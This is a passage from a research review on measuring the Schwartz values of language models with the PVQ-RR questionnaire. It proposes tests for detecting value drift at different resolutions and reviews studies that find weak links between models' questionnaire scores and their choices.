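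The study analysed only the four higher-order values, which define the contrast between personal and social values that it examined, and tested the shortened forms at that level. It therefore can't show whether the rise in self-enhancement came from a greater wish for success, money or control over people. A language model can answer all 57 items every time, so scores for the narrower values remain available.

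### A test of the three resolutions

To find out which resolution detects drift best, researchers need changes whose size and location they already know. They could create these with the method used by Nie and colleagues, by training an open-weight model to give lower ratings to descriptions of one refined value, such as societal security. The descriptions should not repeat any PVQ-RR items, or the model could memorise the answers. A separate set of descriptions would show whether the training had worked.

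The change should be small. If societal security fell by 2.4 points, even a score that averages it with the five other conservation values would nearly always show the drop, so the test couldn't distinguish between the resolutions.

Before training anything, the researchers should decide how to score the answers at four, ten and nineteen values. One reasonable choice is to follow Schwartz and Cieciuch's rules for all three. Under those rules, conservation includes six of the nineteen values, one of which is face. They should also publish the individual answers so that others can try different groupings.

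#### Measuring the noise

The model should answer the full PVQ-RR many times before and after training. Because the wording and order of a prompt affect the scores, researchers should use many versions of the prompt and repeat the same ones after training. Any bias that a prompt causes equally both times then cancels out when they compare the scores.

A wording may still affect the two versions of the model differently. Let D be the standard deviation, across wordings, of the true before-and-after difference, and let r be the standard deviation between runs of the same prompt. With W wordings and R runs of each, the standard error of the average change is

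√(D²/W + 2r²/(WR))

If D is 0.4 and r is 0.5, ten wordings with 30 runs each give a standard error of 0.13. Increasing the runs to 300 per wording hardly reduces it, but using 40 wordings with 30 runs each reduces it to 0.07. Researchers who can read the probability of each answer directly, as in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, don't need repeated runs, but they still need different wordings.

Repeated runs of the unchanged model show how much its answers vary by chance, but they can't provide the whole noise estimate because D is zero when the model is the same on both occasions. The researchers therefore also need sham versions, which are trained in the same way but on unchanged ratings. Any change in a sham version's scores comes from chance or from training in general.

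#### False alarms and detection

For each version, the researchers would divide every score's change by its standard error and keep the largest absolute result, separately for nineteen, ten and four values. They could then use 100 sham versions to set a threshold for each resolution that only 5% of the sham versions exceed. Without these thresholds, nineteen scores might appear more sensitive only because they offer more chances of a false alarm.

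Another 100 sham versions would show whether the false-alarm rate is about 5%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. The detection rate is the share of deliberately changed versions that exceed the threshold. If the true rate were 80%, an estimate from 100 changed versions would have a standard error of four points. Every version is scored at all three resolutions, so the researchers can also count how often one scoring detects a change that another misses.

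A single intervention would show only which scoring is best for that kind of change. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with training that affects all of conservation, and again with training that moves its parts in opposite directions. The table gives the expected detection rates, assuming a standard error of 0.15 for each refined value, independent errors and Bonferroni-corrected thresholds. It counts only scores that include a changed value.

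| Change in centred scores | Nineteen values | Ten values | Four values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal security falls by 0.6 | 84% | 51% | 19% |
| All six values in conservation fall by 0.3 | 64% | 81% | 99% |
| Societal security falls by 0.6, personal security rises by 0.6 | 97% | Under 1% | About 1% |

Measuring nineteen values is best for detecting the narrow change, and measuring four is best for detecting the broad one. Cancellation and noise reduction explain this reversal. Real results may differ, mainly because errors in neighbouring values are probably correlated, which would reduce the advantage of four values for the broad change. If detection rates turned out to be similar at all three resolutions, researchers could choose a resolution on other grounds.

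The test would not show which kind of change is most common when companies update their models. Researchers could measure that by giving the PVQ-RR to successive versions of many models, using the same prompts, and calculating how much of the squared change remains in the ten scores and in the four. Four scores will be enough to detect most drift if updates usually move groups of values together, but many changes will be visible only in the finer scores if updates mostly change single values, as the training by Nie and colleagues was designed to do.

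## Whether questionnaire scores match what models do

A change in a model's value profile matters more if the model also starts to act differently. Researchers test this by comparing questionnaire scores with the choices a model makes or the replies it is likely to write. In people, scores on nineteen values predicted two beliefs slightly better than scores on ten did. None of the studies below makes that comparison for models, and most find only a weak link between scores and behaviour.

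### Advice questions from Reddit

*Knowing But Not Doing* compares PVQ-40 scores with choices in everyday situations. The researchers collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each basic value. The researchers arranged these twenty actions into five questions, each with four options that express different values.

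In one post, a mother is upset that her son's father plans to introduce the boy to his new partner without consulting her. She could insist that he consult her in future, propose a meeting to clarify what they had agreed, focus on how much her son will enjoy the visit, or remind the father of their family traditions.

Ten models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the PVQ-40 and the scenario questions. So did 47 Americans, who each received about 110 of the 15,000 questions. The researchers centred the PVQ-40 scores and counted how often each respondent chose each value. They then compared the average profiles:

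| Profiles compared over ten values | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Models' PVQ-40 scores and models' choices | 0.32 |
| People's PVQ-40 scores and people's choices | 0.41 |
| Models' and people's PVQ-40 scores | 0.91 |
| Models' and people's choices | 0.99 |

The researchers conclude that, in both models and people, stated values differ from the values shown in behavior. But a correlation over ten values must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the correlations of 0.32 and 0.41 don't differ clearly from zero or from each other. Asking more questions wouldn't change that threshold, because the number of values would still be ten.

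The models' choices were also nearly identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Their questionnaire profiles differed more, especially Gemini's, which had an average correlation of 0.70 with the others. Gemini's choices therefore didn't reflect its unusual profile, and there was almost no difference between the models' choices for any questionnaire to predict.

The quality of the options may explain some of this. Even a respondent who values tradition might think that reminding the father about family traditions is poor advice. If the options for tradition and power are often the least sensible, most respondents will avoid them whatever their priorities. Researchers could check this by asking people to rate how sensible each option is.

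Failure to recognise the values is a less likely explanation. When four of the models were asked to pick the option that expressed a given value, they were right 88.7% of the time on average. Accuracy fell slightly when the models had to answer as a person who holds that value. The largest drop was 6.6%, for Gemini on achievement.

### Replies to ordinary questions

*Value Portrait* links text to values by comparing how people rate the text with how they score on a values questionnaire, so nobody has to judge which value the text expresses. The researchers took 104 real questions, some written to chatbots and some to other people, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. Then 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each of the 520 question-reply pairs. The same people answered the PVQ-21. A reply counts as a measure of benevolence,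 for example, if its ratings correlate at 0.3 or more with the raters' benevolence scores.

With 46 raters, chance produces a positive correlation that large about 2% of the time. The researchers tested 5,200 reply-value pairs, so they would expect roughly 110 accidental links even if no reply were related to any value. They found 286, so a fair number may be accidental. But the links do contain real information. In a later check, people rated replies higher when the replies' values matched their own PVQ-21 profile, even when the researchers had not used those people's answers to create the links.

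In *Value Portrait*, researchers asked 44 models the same question about the replies. Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on tradition, power and achievement. On the PVQ-40, the ten models in *Knowing But Not Doing* had the same three values at the bottom, but universalism was at the top instead of security. The two studies tested different sets of models, so the questionnaire may not explain the difference. *Value Portrait* still measures self-description, because the models rate replies rather than write them.

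*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* used the same replies to construct a measure closer to behaviour. For eight open-weight models, the researchers calculated how likely each model was to write each reply, then averaged the results for each value. The PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 ranked the ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. The ranking from the replies had a correlation of only 0.31 with the PVQ-40 and 0.28 with the PVQ-21. Power was higher in the replies than on the PVQ-40 in all eight models, and hedonism was lower.

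The low correlations could mean that models describe themselves inaccurately, but they could also come from noise. Replies linked to the same value were no more alike in probability than randomly grouped replies, so the averages may reflect topic or style more than values. Longer replies are also less probable, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

### Choices that change with the situation

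Lee (2026) collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models for *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*. About a third concern values, and the rest concern kinds of evidence and sources of information. The value questions cover all 45 pairs of the ten basic values in seven fields, such as medicine, education and defence, and vary the severity of the problem and the time available. The model had to invent a dilemma that fitted the description, then choose one of the two values.

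Four models chose universalism most often overall and four chose security. On questions about defence, six models chose security most often, picking it 95% to 99.8% of the time it was offered. Other fields had different effects. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose hedonism 28% of the time overall but 49% in medicine, perhaps because a patient's comfort matters there.

The six models' answers about defence look different when scored at four values. These are the percentages of times that they chose each value, with simple averages for the two broader groups:

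| Model | Security | Universalism | Conservation | Self-transcendence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.3 | 90.4 | 68.7 | 78.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.1 | 66.4 | 50.9 | 67.8 |
| Mimo V2 Flash | 95.8 | 75.8 | 59.1 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Lite | 98.0 | 83.7 | 64.9 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 99.8 | 81.5 | 66.4 | 76.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 97.8 | 84.4 | 69.0 | 83.3 |

In every row, security is the top value, but conservation, the group that includes it, scores lower than self-transcendence. This is because conservation also includes tradition and conformity, which the models chose much less often. The four scores alone therefore don't show the main effect of the defence setting.

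The models' choices also depended on the details of the dilemma. When a model invented five dilemmas for the same conditions, it made the same choice in all five only 57% to 69% of the time. When it received the same prompt again weeks later, its choice matched the earlier one 92% to 99% of the time. With two options, at least three of five choices must agree, so that agreement isn't evidence of stable preferences, although Lee treats it as such.

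These results show that one questionnaire profile can't predict the order of a model's choices in every field. It could still predict which of two models will choose security more often in the same situation. To test that, researchers would need to give all the models the same dilemmas, because a model that writes its own can make its favourite value look like the better choice. They should also avoid labelling the options with the values, as this study did.

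### Two earlier tests

Kovač and colleagues tested whether scores predict generosity. Models playing Tolkien's characters decided how many of ten coins to give a beggar. In the most stable models, characters with higher universalism and benevolence scores gave more, and those with higher power and achievement scores gave less. These correlations all had the expected signs but were weaker than 0.3.

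That is less disappointing than it sounds, because neither measure was stable. For Mixtral, the characters' order had a stability of 0.43 on the questionnaire and 0.31 on donations. Even if the stable part of a character's values completely determined the stable part of its donations, the expected correlation would be only about

√(0.43 × 0.31) = 0.37

This assumes that the conversation before each test affected scores and donations independently. The results don't show whether measuring four, ten or nineteen values works best. Universalism and benevolence pointed in the opposite direction from power and achievement, so the four higher-order values might have predicted donations equally well.

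Hadar-Shoval and colleagues presented two mental health dilemmas, ten times each, to their four models from 2023. One dilemma set universalism against power, and the other set self-direction against tradition. The models chose universalism and self-direction every time, so all 80 choices matched their profiles.

Scores at four, ten and nineteen values all predict these results perfectly, because the options come from opposite sides of the value circle. A rule that ignores the questionnaire and always picks universalism and self-direction predicts them equally well, so a useful test would need some models to choose differently from others.

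### Would finer scores predict better?

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) used 56 single values from Schwartz's earlier work, such as loyalty and social power. They asked seven models whether they agreed with each value in 132 combinations of country and topic, such as health in Nigeria. They then asked the models to choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it.

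The action matched the stated view in 81% to 86% of cases. This is better than chance, but two unrelated sets of answers would match about 58% to 68% of the time because models agreed with most values. Shen and colleagues emphasise a stricter measure, the F1 score, which focuses on the rarer cases of disagreement. It ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match.

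GPT-4o-mini had some of its largest gaps between statements and actions on "independent" and "choosing own goals", while most other gaps were small. An average over all values would hide this. Researchers could group the 56 values into ten and into four to see which level of detail best links statements to actions, but Shen and colleagues didn't.

Making the questions more specific may not be enough to make scores match behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements directly into scenarios, but models' ratings of the statements still often failed to predict which models would act as the statements described more than others. The problem also appears with questionnaires written for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* asked about typical chatbot behaviour, such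 as refusing too many requests, and found an average correlation of only 0.09 between models' self-ratings and people's ratings of their replies.

Most behavioural tests of Schwartz's values use ten values rather than nineteen. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), which compares the values that models recommend with those in their advice, is another example. One reason for using ten is that the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 can't provide nineteen scores. Another is that nineteen values take more work to test. They form 171 pairs instead of 45, so Lee's design would need 53,865 value questions per model instead of 14,175. To estimate people's choices as precisely as in *Knowing But Not Doing*, researchers would need about 203 scenarios per person instead of 107, in a session that already takes around two hours.

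Options for nineteen values are also harder to write, because an action that expresses caring often expresses dependability too. As a result, claims about the narrower values often have no behavioural evidence. For example, the advice to choose Mistral, Claude or DeepSeek for work where rules matter relied on questionnaire scores for conformity–rules.

### Scenarios for two kinds of security

Personal and societal security are a good pair to test because they had different links with people's views on immigration. Suppose that model A scores high on personal security and low on societal security, while model B does the reverse. If their average security scores are equal, the ten-value score predicts no difference between them. The nineteen-value scores predict different advice:

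| A user asks whether to | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Take a dangerous shortcut on a hike to save two hours | More likely to advise against it | Less likely to advise against it |
| Support a snap election that could remove a corrupt government but leave the country unstable for months | Less likely to advise against it | More likely to advise against it |
| Leave a tense border region or stay and join its understaffed civil defence | More likely to suggest leaving | More likely to suggest staying |

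The first two scenarios each involve one kind of security, while the third requires a choice between them. Other values matter in all three. For instance, joining the civil defence also helps neighbours, so a model's recommendation to join might reflect benevolence. Researchers would therefore need many scenarios in which the other values favour each side equally often. They should also ask people to rate the options, to check that neither is simply better advice.

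The next step is to test, across many models, whether the gap between a model's two security scores correlates with its choices. With 30 models, a correlation of about 0.36 would be statistically significant. If the single security score predicted the first two kinds of choice equally well, researchers would have little reason to split it in two for this purpose.

GPT-4o-mini scored much higher on societal security in the conversation format than in the one-shot format. Researchers could also run an easier test by presenting the scenarios in both formats. If the model's advice stayed the same in both, the higher score would probably reflect how it answers questionnaires.

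The questionnaire and the scenarios should be in separate conversations. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) points out that a model may otherwise act consistently with its questionnaire answers only because they are still in the prompt.

Some of the materials for nineteen-value tests already exist. *The Culture Within* (2026) has scenarios with two possible responses, based on cultural norms that a model matched to the refined values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* prompts a model to rate a reply on all nineteen values and to ignore any value that the reply merely names. Researchers could use this prompt to study ordinary advice as well as multiple-choice answers. People should check a sample of the ratings, because in the study of 25 models, self-ratings of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other models but at only 0.18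 with ratings by people.

### Questionnaires and self-presentation

Questionnaire scores may measure how a model presents itself even if they don't predict its actions. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* provides good evidence for this. Models could usually tell which value a PVQ-40 item measured, with an average F1 score of 0.69, but they scored only 0.09 on the *Value Portrait* replies.

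The researchers also compared four base models with the versions trained to follow instructions. The value that an item measures explained 42% of the variation in the base models' PVQ-40 answers and 61% in the trained models'. When they reworded the items to make the values less obvious, it explained about 45% for both. This suggests that the training teaches models to respond to recognisable values in a particular way, though four pairs of models are too few to be sure.

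When models answered as a persona, such as an older person or a left-wing voter, their PVQ-40 scores usually shifted in the same direction as those of real people in that group, but the probabilities of their replies to ordinary questions did not.

How a model describes itself can matter even if the description doesn't predict its behaviour. Users may ask an assistant what it cares about, and a developer may want to know if a new version has begun to describe itself as ambitious. Nineteen scores can capture these self-descriptions in more detail than ten or four. But a hospital choosing a model because it follows rules needs to know what the model does when a rule is inconvenient, and it can't learn that from a high conformity–rules score.
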